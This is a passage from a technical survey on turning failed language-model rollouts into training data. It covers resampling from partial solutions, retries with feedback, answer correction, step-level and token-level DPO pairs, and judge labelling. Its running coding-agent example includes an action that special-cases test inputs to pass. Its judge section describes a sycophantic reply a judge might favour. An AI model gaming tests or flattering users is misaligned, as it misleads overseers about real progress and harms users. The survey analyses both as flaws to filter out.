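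The two methods had very different numbers of attempts, though. A problem with 32 failed solutions can provide up to 32 sound parts, and so up to 1,024 further attempts. Sampling from scratch also solves more problems when given more attempts. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, a version of the same model trained with GRPO solved 38.3% within 32 attempts, 44.0% within 64 and 49.9% within 128. If each doubling kept adding nearly six points, about a thousand attempts from scratch would solve eight or nine more problems out of 30, as many as the sound parts did. The experiment therefore shows that the model could solve these problems, but not how much the sound parts helped.

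*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares the two more fairly, at equal token budgets. In all nine settings that allowed an exact match, continuing the model's own partial reasoning beat restarting, with a median gain of 0.31 in success rate. Longer restarts mostly caught up, with the longest reaching the target success rate in 11 of 13 settings and matching the rate from the partial reasoning in 9. So keeping a prefix mainly saves computation, and there is little evidence that it solves problems restarts never could. The saving still helps in making training data, where the compute budget for rollouts is often the limit.

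The saving depends on where the attempt is cut. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to problems from the 2026 AIME, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the solutions it plots, success was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Similarly, eight rollouts from before the coding agent's choice include a pass 94% of the time, but eight from just after action B include one only 57% of the time. Even an accurate cut does not always help. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) resampled from the last valid segment before the failure began. This led to correct solutions for some failures, while others persisted across all the continuations.

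When an agent fails early, it has little completed work to lose, so starting over can be better than resuming. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that restarted after early failures completed 58 of 60 goals correctly at a temperature of 0.7, compared with 47 of 60 for agents that resumed. The gap was wider for the small model Qwen3 4B, at 40 of 40 compared with 24 of 40. On the study's main model, restarting used 22% less energy per successful goal, because resuming failed more often and its recoveries used extra energy.

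### Training on the sound part

Liu and colleagues also use the sound part of a failed solution for training. GRPO penalises these correct early steps along with the rest. Their method, VPPO, gives tokens in the sound part half the credit of a correct solution and later tokens none, then subtracts the group's average. The model can therefore learn even from a group of eight failures. They prove that, in an idealised reasoning tree with *H* steps and few correct paths, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $2^H$ with the ordinary reward and at most roughly in proportion to *H* with theirs.

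The first version of this reward led the model to split its work into more and more small steps, because this moved text from the faulty step into the sound part, which was rewarded. Leaving the end of the sound part unrewarded, over a length equal to that of the question, stopped most of this splitting.

With that change, the average score over eight mathematics tests rose slightly for all three models: from 33.7% under GRPO to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. The share of AIME problems solved within 128 attempts also rose, by 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points. The extra scoring made each training step take about 1.1 times as long.

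### Retrying with feedback

A retry can also include information about what went wrong, such as an error message or the model's own explanation of its failure. A fair test compares such retries with fresh samples on the same budget. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) separates three claims that people tend to accept together: that showing a model its failed code again helps, that including the output from running the code helps further, and that retrying with feedback beats fresh sampling on the same budget.

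For small models, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found little support for any of them. It tested code models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing up to eight attempts. Compared with blind resampling, showing a model its own failed program with uninformative feedback lowered the pass rate by 6.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.9 points at 3 billion. Replacing the uninformative feedback with real feedback changed the pass rate by 0.0, 2.6 and 0.8 points across the three sizes, and none of these differences was statistically significant. At 7 billion parameters, reflection did 0.8 points better than blind resampling, which was also not significant, and used two and a half times as many output tokens.

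Stronger models seem to make better use of feedback. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four models each had up to five attempts per problem on HumanEval, a programming test. Repairing failed code using error messages matched or beat independent sampling for all but the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, and used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But the repairs ran at temperature zero and the independent samples at 0.8, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback.

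Whether to resample also depends on the kind of error. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* suggests that weaker models should repair errors that the error message helps diagnose, and resample after a failed assertion, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. The coding agent's failed test could easily be a failed assertion. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) cites a similar finding from competitive programming, where repeated repair can do worse than repeated sampling because the difficulty is in understanding the problem.

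Aphale and Singh ran the most careful test of what feedback contributes. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack cubes. After a failure the scene was back in its original state for each of up to five retries. A fixed table turned each of 14 kinds of failure into a short piece of advice, such as to grasp the object at its centre. They tried different prompts on the same 252 failures:

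| What the retry prompt adds | Failures recovered within five retries |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain resampling) | 68.3% |
| Advice matched to the failure | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different kind of failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice per task | 86.1% |
| A repeat of rules already in the prompt | 61.1% |
| Matched advice and the failed program, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

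Advice improved success by 17.1 points over plain resampling (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 24.2). Matching the advice to the failure made no detectable difference, although the interval for that comparison, from −6.3 to +4.8 points, allows a modest effect either way. The advice also did not have to come after a failure. When Aphale and Singh gave a fixed guided prompt from the start, first-try success on 700 new scenes rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. Success within six tries was 92.4%, compared with 89.6% for advice matched to each failure. That prompt also changed the general instruction, so the advice may not account for all of the gain.

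The poor result for editing may have a similar complication, because the editing prompt changed both the instruction and the information the model was given. Edited programs did differ less from the failed program than fresh ones did, which would make it harder to replace a bad plan. Reflection also did worse than resampling in an earlier run, recovering 56.0% of failures compared with 70.6%.

Advice that does not suit the task can do harm. On a task that required grasping a nut by its rim, the standard advice to grasp the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, recovered the same 52 of 55 failures with and without advice.

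For someone collecting training data, these results suggest treating feedback mainly as a way to make good actions more frequent. A general hint is easier to produce than a diagnosis and doesn't require a failed attempt, so it is preferable if it increases good actions as much.

### Going back to the wrong turn with a remark

Some failures contain information that a fresh attempt would lack. In *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the agent reflects on a failed attempt by naming the earliest turn it judges to be wrong and writing a short remark about the failure. The program restores the environment to that turn, and the agent continues with the remark in its prompt. If the retry succeeds, training gives some of the credit to the turns before the wrong one, but none to the wrong turn or those after it. The agent also earns a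 reward when its reflection leads to a successful retry.

They trained Qwen3-4B this way and compared it with two other methods. MetaRL also uses reflection but restarts each task from the beginning, and GiGPO trains without reflection. The largest gain was in Minesweeper, on a six-by-six board with three mines. Within three attempts, pivotal-aware retry solved 78.1% of the games, MetaRL 61.5% and GiGPO 48.4%. Removing any one part of the method lost most of the gain over GiGPO. It solved 50.5% of the games without the remark, 61.5% with full restarts and 54.6% without the credit rule.

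Minesweeper is a favourable case because a fatal move reveals where a mine is and the retry returns to the same board. The remark can therefore include the mine's location, which blind resampling would never add to the prompt. The gain over MetaRL was smaller on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, at 94.5% against 86.7%.

Success on the first attempt is the better sign of what the model has learned, because the agent has no earlier failure to draw on. First-attempt success was higher than under GiGPO in Minesweeper (48.4% against 42.2%) and on ALFWorld (89.8% against 85.9%), but slightly lower on WebShop (66.7% against 67.9%). The method relies on the agent finding where it went wrong, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken reflection can make the retry less effective.

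### Correcting the failed answer

When the correct answer is known, a model can use it to rewrite its failed solution. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, propose this as a replacement for long searches. Their method, PACE, works in four steps:

1. Draw two solutions to a problem. If one is right and the other wrong, use them as a preference pair. If both are right, drop the problem.
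2. If both are wrong, show the model a failed solution and the correct answer, and ask it to find where the solution went wrong and write a corrected one.
3. Remove the final answer from the corrected solution and have the model derive it again from the reasoning, with greedy decoding. Discard the correction if the answer does not come out right.
4. Pair the surviving correction with the failed solution and train with DPO.

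The third step guards against reasoning that merely leads up to an answer the model has already seen. *STaR* used the same kind of hint, but it did not have the model correct a failed solution and did not include this test.

The experiments compare PACE with a method that draws up to 16 solutions per problem and pairs a correct one with a random failure. PACE took about a fifth to a quarter of the time that method needed with 16 solutions, but it did not clearly improve accuracy. Its average over five mathematics tests was 22.2% against 20.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 57.5% against 57.8% for Qwen3-4B, and 57.6% against 56.9% for Qwen3-8B. On Llama, drawing two solutions and making no corrections gave 21.7%, and the half-point difference from PACE is within the spread between runs. On a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy without extended reasoning rose steadily from 33.7% with two solutions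 per problem to 36.3% with sixteen, while PACE reached 34.1%.

The failed solution mattered more than the correct answer. When Rao and colleagues gave Llama only the correct answer, the average fell to 18.0%, below the result with no corrections. Training only on the corrected solutions, without failures to compare them with, gave 11.0%.

Their case against long searches rests on accuracy and the size of policy changes, as well as time. When a problem needed two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, human graders found errors in 28% of the accepted solutions, compared with 49% when it needed five to eight. Rare answers also require larger changes to the policy. Llama's KL divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.0071 after training on searches of 16 and 0.0029 with PACE.

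### Actions with almost no probability

Resampling fails when the model very rarely takes the better action. It takes about 3/*q* rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with a small probability *q*. The earlier variant of the coding agent takes B 98% of the time and A only 2%, and a rollout has probability 0.014 of beginning with A and passing. Eight rollouts have an 11% chance of including such a rollout, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 210 rollouts. Eight rollouts have a 61% chance of including at least one pass, but nearly all passes follow B, so a search that stops at the first success would usually miss the better action.

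A higher temperature helps to some extent. If A and B were single tokens, doubling the temperature would raise A's probability from 2% to 12.5%. But it would also make unlikely tokens more frequent in the rest of the rollout, where many of them are mistakes. Hints and corrections are more selective because they raise the probability of particular actions.

Training on sampled alternatives may not help where the initial policy never succeeds. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two robotic hands to pick up four objects from a grid of positions. The method collects successful and failed continuations from similar moments in failed attempts and learns from both. After two rounds of training, the success rate rose from 51.0% to 71.7% at the 29 positions where the initial policy had succeeded at least once in ten trials, but stayed at zero at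 the other 43.

Zhan and colleagues rightly note that a lack of sampled successes does not prove that success is impossible. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. But there were 860 further failures at the 43 positions, which puts the average success rate there below about 0.4%. Training made the policy more reliable at positions where it already succeeded occasionally, but did not help at the rest.

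### States from which few continuations succeed

Repeated attempts are also less useful when the failure changes the situation. In *FAR* (2026), Hao, Syed and colleagues let a robot try again without resetting the scene, so it had to deal with an object it had knocked over or pushed away. On a simulated cube-poking task, success was 36.0% with one attempt and 37.3% with up to five. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of five would have succeeded 89% of the time. Adapting the policy after each failure, by training it briefly to prefer other actions, and adding small random movements raised success only to 39.3%. Across six tasks, average success was 47.0% with one attempt, 59.1% with plain retries and 63.4% with adaptation.

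A language model can enter such a state through its own text alone. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, looked for short phrases that predict failure in a model's rollouts. On GSM8K, the phrases for the small model OLMo2-1B were often announcements of a check, such as "Let's recheck". Late in training, rollouts containing any of a set of failure phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Stronger models had trouble in more specific places. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote "the inverse of A" in 56 rollouts, and none of them reached the right answer. The phrases may not cause the failures, and Wang and Chen treat them only as signs that the model has reached a state from which it seldom recovers.

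Going back further often solves the problem. For 46% of the GSM8K questions on which OLMo2-1B entered one of these states, at least one of the other four rollouts was correct. More samples would presumably have raised that share. But ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the model to avoid the bad states. Over 210 training steps, accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.2% to 47%, while the share of rollouts that entered bad states stayed between 5% and 7%. The success rate from within those states rose only in line with overall accuracy.

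Wang and Chen therefore tried to supply what was missing by training the base model further before reinforcement learning. They searched the pretraining text for passages containing the failure phrases, trained the model on 35 million tokens of them, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning. In 10 of 11 settings, this beat further training on an equal amount of text chosen with neutral phrases. In the clearest test, with three training runs per condition on GSM8K, the model scored 38.2% with the targeted text, 36.2% with the neutral text, and 37.4% with no further pretraining. The targeted text's 0.8-point gain over no further pretraining was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

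The extra training text helped much more with missing skills than with unproductive habits. The success rate after the phrase "the inverse of A" rose from zero to 49.9%, while the rate after "Let's recheck" rose from 5.6% to 6.3%. A worked example can teach a model how to invert a matrix, but a reminder to check helps only if the model can then find the mistake. The 49.9% probably overstates the improvement, because "the inverse of A" appeared in 2,219 rollouts after the extra training, up from 56, and many of the later successes may have come from easier questions.

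## Turning rollouts into preference pairs

After resampling, a task has some attempts that passed and some that failed. Preference training compares them two at a time, so what the model learns depends on which texts are paired and where each one starts and stops.

### What goes into a pair

A pair can consist of whole answers, continuations of a shared prefix, single steps or single tokens. For the coding agent, the options look like this:

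| Unit | Shared context | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | The task | Everything in an attempt that passed | Everything in an attempt that failed |
| Continuations | The task and all steps before the choice | Action A and everything after it, up to the passed test | Action B and everything after it, up to the failed test |
| Steps | The task and all steps before the choice | Action A only | Action B only |
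| Tokens | The task and all text before one token | A token that raises the chance of a pass | A token that lowers it |

Whole answers are the cheapest option, because any pass can go with any failure and nobody has to look for the decision point. But they compare actions only loosely. Suppose the coding agent makes many attempts, and a program pairs each pass with a random failure. Given the agent's probabilities and pass rates, the pairs divide as follows:

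- 42% set A above B, which is the lesson the agent needs.
- 27% set C above B, because the test accepts C.
- 21% have B on both sides and contain no information about the choice.
- 2% set B above A, because B sometimes works and A sometimes doesn't.
- The other 8% are mostly comparisons of A with itself or with C.

Fewer than half of the pairs therefore train the model towards the right preference. Going back to the choice and comparing the measured pass rates of A and B removes the empty and reversed pairs, but not the pairs that favour C, since C really does pass the test more often.

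### How whole answers misplace credit

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so DPO on whole answers trains the model to raise the probability of every token in the chosen answer and lower that of every token in the rejected one. This reinforces any wrong steps in the chosen answer that the model recovered from, and discourages the correct steps that usually begin a rejected answer.

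The pushes also differ in size, for a reason that has nothing to do with merit. The derivative of a token's log probability with respect to its own raw score is

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(v \mid s)}{\partial z_v} = 1 - \pi(v \mid s)$$

so an unlikely token gets a bigger push than a likely one. In the GPT-4o solution that Abdin and colleagues analysed, the helpful token "negative" gets a push of 0.69 (1 − 0.31) and the harmful token "(a)" a push of 0.88 (1 − 0.12). If this solution were the chosen side of a pair, training would reinforce the harmful token more strongly than the helpful one. Many other tokens in the solution were also unlikely but made no difference to success, and their pushes add noise. Abdin and colleagues argue further that once two answers have gone separate ways, comparing their token probabilities means little, so the signal should come from the first tokens after they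 part.

Some of these errors cancel out over many pairs. If a harmless step appears equally often in passing and failing rollouts, training raises its probability in some pairs and lowers it in others, so the probability barely changes. But there are usually only a few pairs per problem, and a bad step that occurs mostly in passing rollouts gets reinforced however many pairs there are.

### The value of a single step

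*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) gave a theoretical account of comparing steps instead. It starts from the Q-function, reinforcement learning's term for the expected future reward after an action. With a pass-or-fail checker, the Q-value of a step is the chance that the solution passes if a given policy completes it from there. If the model itself completes the solution, this chance is the $p(s,a)$ used earlier, and the step's advantage is still $p(s,a) - p(s)$.

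Setlur and colleagues let a stronger policy do the completing: the best of five attempts by the model. The Q-value of a step is then the pass@5 from that point. For the coding agent, the chance of success before the choice rises from 0.30 to 0.83, and the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | Q-value, one completion | Advantage | Q-value, best of five | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.40 | 0.998 | +0.17 |
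| B | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
| C | 0.90 | +0.60 | 1.00 | +0.17 |

Best-of-five values remove most of the difference between the two actions that usually pass and make the bad action stand out, so they are useful for finding steps that are hard to recover from. Setlur and colleagues also chose them because a pass-or-fail result varies less when success is nearly certain. The variance of a single result does fall for action A, from 0.21 to 0.002, but it rises for action B, from 0.09 to 0.24. Each result also now requires five completions.

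Their training method, per-step DPO, follows the search for the first pit in *Self-Explore*:

1. Sample failed solutions to a problem. In most experiments there were eight.
2. Estimate the Q-value of every step in each of them with fresh completions.
3. Cut the failed solution after the first step with the lowest Q-value.
4. Use the cut solution as the rejected side and a complete correct solution to the same problem as the chosen side.
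5. Train on the pairs with DPO.

A fuller version also takes correct solutions and cuts them after the first step with a low Q-value. This catches bad steps that the model later recovered from, which checking only the final answer would miss.

### Why step pairs amount to reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO on one particular kind of pair has the same optimum as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. That method trains a model to imitate its own steps, weighting each one by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage, so that better steps count for more.

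The theorem has four conditions:

- The two sides share a prefix, which the starting model wrote.
- The next step on each side is a sample from the starting model.
- The better step wins only with a certain probability. If the advantages are $A_1$ and $A_2$, the first step wins with probability $\sigma(A_1 - A_2)$.
- The advantages are exact, and DPO training reaches its optimum.

The proof is short. If a reward produces the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, DPO finds the best policy for that reward. Here the advantages produce the labels, so the advantage takes the place of the reward in the solution:

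$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

For the coding agent, A would win 65% of its comparisons with B, because σ(0.40 + 0.20) is 0.65. With $\beta$ at 0.5 and the one-completion advantages, the probability of A rises from 0.20 to 0.36, B falls from 0.70 to 0.38, and C rises from 0.10 to 0.27, the largest proportional gain. Training doesn't require computing the advantages, because the label frequencies already reflect them, along with the checker's mistakes.

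Practice departs from these conditions in two ways. First, most methods for building pairs always mark the better step as chosen. If A is always chosen, a larger margin always means a smaller loss, so $\beta$ no longer determines where the policy ends up, and a long enough run would drive B's probability towards zero. Second, the chosen side of each pair in the experiments was a complete solution written separately, and the rejected side still included the sound steps before the cut. The theorem therefore explains why comparing steps should help, but it doesn't guarantee the results of this method.

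Setlur and colleagues' guarantee is a lower bound on the improvement over the starting model, and any overestimate of the advantages also reduces that bound. Best-of-five values can lead to overestimated advantages because a single lucky completion can make a bad step look good.

### Twice the data and eight times the data

To measure the benefit, Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, along with solutions. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B on sets of different sizes and compared three ways of using the same problems:

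- Fine-tuning on the solutions by the larger models was the baseline.
- Fine-tuning on correct solutions by the fine-tuned model itself, with up to four per problem, did as well as the baseline with twice as many problems.
- Adding failures through per-step DPO did as well as the baseline with eight times as many.

Training on the model's own solutions gave better results largely because the base model already assigned them a higher probability than the larger models' solutions. Setlur and colleagues suggest that it therefore had less need to memorise them. Even with only one solution per problem, training on the model's own solutions beat training on the larger models' solutions by more than a percentage point.

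Eight times the data is a smaller improvement than it sounds, because the error rate fell slowly as data was added. In the baseline, it fell roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where *D* is the number of problems. By those formulas, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, while twice the data removes about 10% and 3%. The gains are still useful because they come from problems already available, but they require many extra rollouts.

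Standard DPO, which paired a correct solution with an arbitrary incorrect one, did not improve on the baseline, and tuning $\beta$ did not fully prevent its performance from getting worse. Pairing each correct solution with the incorrect one that differed most in wording helped somewhat, but still did worse than per-step DPO. Setlur and colleagues measured average Q-values along the solutions and found that only per-step DPO raised them at every step. The fuller version of per-step DPO, which also cuts correct solutions, lowered the error on MATH further at every data size.

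The benefit also depends on the starting model, as an experiment with a puzzle showed. The model sees a star-shaped graph and has to write out the path between the centre and the end of one arm. Only the first node after the centre is hard to choose, since the rest of the path can be copied from the graph. Per-step DPO taught the model to choose that node when training started from a lightly trained checkpoint or the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. When it started from a heavily trained model that had memorised its training graphs, it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. That model nearly always succeeded on the training graphs, whichever node it was choosing, so the comparisons gave it nothing to learn from at the critical node.

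### Where each side should end

A shared prefix still leaves open how much of each continuation to include. Hwang and colleagues tested this by training DeepSeek-Math-7B on four kinds of pair. In the last three rows, both sides start just before the first pit:

| Chosen side | Rejected side | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole incorrect solution | 74.83% | 34.92% |
| First correct step only | The pit only | 75.74% | 35.76% |
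| Full correct continuation | The pit and everything after it | 75.89% | 36.82% |
| Full correct continuation | The pit only | 78.47% | 37.68% |

The best pairs beat ordinary ones by 3.6 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH, more than sampling error would explain on either test. Training on ordinary pairs hardly changed the model's MATH score, which was 34.82% beforehand. The ranking of the three step-level versions is less certain, because some of the differences between them are small.

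Hwang and colleagues end the rejected response at the pit because the steps after it can still be sound. After an arithmetic slip, for example, the following lines may apply the right method to the wrong number. Training the model to make those lines less likely would discourage good reasoning and could make its writing less coherent.

The chosen side differs from the rejected side because a full continuation shows the model how to finish from that point. Pairs of single steps are closest to Setlur and colleagues' theorem, but they gave the smallest gain of the three. A likely reason is that a long chosen side also provides many correct tokens to imitate, which matters when training data is limited. However, the continuation may also contain bad steps.

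Abdin and colleagues instead shortened both sides of the pair to one token. In one example, phi-4 is writing a Python function to check whether one number is a third of another. At the pivotal token, the good choice begins a test for divisibility by 3, and the bad one begins a different expression. Both tokens come from rollouts that the search had already generated to estimate the chance of success, so the pair requires no extra sampling.

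Phi-4 was trained on about 250,000 preference pairs, over half of them from multiple-choice questions and most of the rest from mathematics and code. Its score rose from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH. It also rose by 8 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 2 on the programming test HumanEval. The GPQA gain is only about a dozen questions, but scores rose on several reasoning tests, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

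These results show that single-token pairs can work in a full-scale training run. Abdin and colleagues did not train a version of phi-4 on longer pairs from the same questions with the same answer keys, so the results don't show whether single tokens are better than steps or continuations.

### How bad the rejected side should be

When there are many failures to choose from, pairing the best answer with the worst one doesn't work best, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They drew 200 answers to each prompt from four language models and scored them with a reward model. From these they picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those nearest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. This gave 21 kinds of pair, and they trained each of the four models on each kind.

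The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test. The chosen answer in each pair is the best of the 200.

| Starting model | Rejected side: the worst answer | Rejected side: two standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 15.9% | 19.6% |
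| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 33.5% | 34.2% |

A rejected answer that is too good is a bigger problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 25.9% when the best answer was paired with an answer two standard deviations *above* the mean. The loss hardly fell during training, probably because the two answers were too similar to tell apart. The loss fell furthest when the worst answer was the rejected one, but the model did less well on the test, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may be broken in some obvious way, and learning to avoid it would teach the model little about its usual mistakes.

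This also explains why drawing more samples can do harm. If the rejected answer is always the worst one, it gets more extreme as the number of samples grows. Xiao and colleagues instead choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of only five. With 400 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1% this way, against 42.0% with the best and worst of all 400. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for an answer two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, it is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below, but the exact position seems to matter little. For the same model, rejecting answers one standard deviation below the mean gave 47.8%, almost as much as rejecting those two below.

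These numbers come from whole answers with graded scores, so they don't carry over directly to steps that pass or fail, though the principle probably does. Action B is a better choice for the rejected side than an absurd action, such as deleting the program, because B is the mistake the coding agent usually makes. Deleting the program would have a pass rate of zero, but the agent almost never does that, so a pair that rejects it would change little.

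### Pairs for agents

For an agent, the shared context includes both the text so far and the state of its environment. Two attempts at the same task soon reach different screens or files, and an action from one may make no sense in the other. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) therefore reject whole-attempt pairs for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They compare a failed attempt with a successful one at the same or an equivalent task, and look for the forking point, the first step where the actions differ but the situations are still functionally the same. They build two kinds of pair from this point.

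At the fork, the agent's action is the rejected side and a better action in the same situation is the chosen side. The better action comes from the successful attempt if a vision-language model can match the two situations, and otherwise another model writes it. One step later, after the error, the rejected side is the agent carrying on as if nothing were wrong, and the chosen side is reasoning in which the agent notices the unexpected screen and plans a way back.

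For the coding agent, training on a pair at the fork makes A more likely and B less likely. Training on a pair after the fork raises the pass rate following B without changing how often the agent takes B. Since the agent takes B 70% of the time, raising that pass rate by ten points raises the overall pass rate by seven. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* uses recovery pairs for written solutions as well.

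In this 2026 paper, the chosen text first describes the flaw in the wrong step and then gives the corrected step. In one version, the model writes both parts itself. Another version adds a stronger model's explanation of the error.

Training on Xue and colleagues' pairs raised the success rate on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, by 3.2 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter agent and 3.0 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. The preceding stage, fine-tuning on successful attempts alone, had raised it by 3.1 and 3.7 points. Learning from failures therefore helped about as much as learning from successes had. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the forking points, because the published comparison doesn't include a version trained on pairs of whole attempts. Success rates also vary between identical runs, since delays and small differences in what appears on screen can change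 the outcome.

The first difference between two attempts may not be the mistake. A failed attempt may open a menu where the successful one used a keyboard shortcut, and go wrong only ten steps later. A preference pair built from that first difference would then teach the agent to avoid a harmless action. Running a few rollouts from each of the two actions would reveal this, but would take more compute.

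Other methods have a stronger model look for the mistake. In *BOUND* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, a teacher model corrects the agent's wrong step, and the agent's own step becomes the rejected side. Both sides share the same question, history and evidence, and a filter removes pairs that differ only superficially. *BOUND* also makes pairs from successful attempts, with the agent's first well-supported answer as the chosen side and an unnecessary extra search as the rejected side. This should help the agent learn when to stop, although the extra search is invented and may not be a mistake the agent often makes.

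A failed attempt can contain several mistakes, and every step after the first mistake starts from a situation the agent should never have reached. *MiRL* (2026) addresses this for command-line agents. A checking model examines each step before the agent carries it out. If the step seems likely to lead to failure, a teacher writes a replacement from the same prefix and the attempt continues from there, so later mistakes are found in a situation unaffected by earlier ones. The attempt ends if the teacher fails three times to write a step that passes the check. *MiRL* uses the recorded errors for reinforcement learning, but each comes with its prefix and could be used equally well in a preference pair.

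In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) turn pivotal decision points from research attempts into preference pairs for training a model that does legal, tax and news research. On long research tasks, the larger Thomson model beat the open-weight model it started from by 1.6 points in law and by 3.7 points in both tax and journalism. Those gains come from the whole training programme, which also included end-to-end reinforcement learning, so they don't measure the effect of the pairs alone.

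Checking single actions removes the need for rollouts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on training with small budgets, describes pairs for a web agent in which both actions start from the same page, and a guardrail accepts one and rejects the other. These pairs take little compute to produce, and the check is precise, but an action that passes may not be useful. Suppose a guardrail for the coding agent rejects any code that special-cases the test's inputs. It rejects C and accepts both A and B, so it can't rank A against B. If training removed C and left the ratio of A to B unchanged, the agent would take B 78% of the time, and the share of attempts that end in a real fix would rise only from 21% to 23%.

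### When a judge decides

Many tasks, such as writing a debate speech or replying to a worried patient, have no answer key or test suite for deciding which of two responses is better. A person or a judge model has to label these pairs.

Phi-4 went through a round of training on such pairs as well. Abdin and colleagues collected about 850,000 pairs of whole answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself. GPT-4o scored each answer for accuracy, style and detail, and the answer with the higher score for accuracy, or the higher average, became the chosen side. They measured this round alone, the single-token round alone, and the two in sequence:

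| Test | Before either | Single-token pairs | Judge-labelled pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The judge's labels barely helped on MATH, where correctness is easy to check, and helped most on ArenaHard. But a GPT-4 model also grades ArenaHard, so part of that gain may come from the two judges favoring the same kinds of answers. The 11-point fall on DROP suggests that answers a judge rates highly can do worse under another form of scoring, although Abdin and colleagues think the DROP score understates the model's ability.

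Branching can make a judge's task easier. To compare two speeches at the same point in a debate, one can continue the debate several times after each speech and have the judge decide who won each time. The average verdict for each speech then serves as its pass rate. The judge doesn't have to predict how a speech will affect the outcome, and both speeches follow the same earlier debate.

Branching from a shared prefix does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose a patient with a cold insists on antibiotics. One reply explains again why they would not help, and the other is sycophantic and gives in. The shared prefix isolates this choice, but a judge that rewards warmth and satisfaction may still score the sycophantic reply higher. Continuing the conversation would not reveal the mistake, because it would only show that the patient was happier.

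Taking a majority vote over many verdicts removes random errors but strengthens a consistent bias like this one. If the judge picks the sycophantic reply 60% of the time, a majority vote over 25 independent verdicts picks it about 85% of the time. Using single verdicts as labels doesn't avoid the bias either. At DPO's optimum, a 60% preference multiplies the odds of the sycophantic reply by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.25 with $\beta$ at 0.5 and about 58 with $\beta$ at 0.1. A better remedy is to give the judge the medical facts and have it first decide whether each reply is correct, so that tone matters only when both are correct.

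## The preference boundary: what training changes when one action is reinforced over another

A preference pair marks one of two actions as better in one situation. The agent's later behavior depends on how far training shifts the odds between the two actions, and on where else it causes a similar shift.

### Moving the boundary or growing more confident

For actions A and B in situation $s$, the log-odds are

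$$\ell(s) = \log \frac{\pi(A \mid s)}{\pi(B \mid s)}$$

The log-odds of A over B are positive where the model is more likely to take A and negative where it is more likely to take B. The preference boundary is the set of situations where they are zero. The coding agent takes A and B with odds of 2 to 7, so its log-odds are −1.25 and its situation is on B's side of the boundary.

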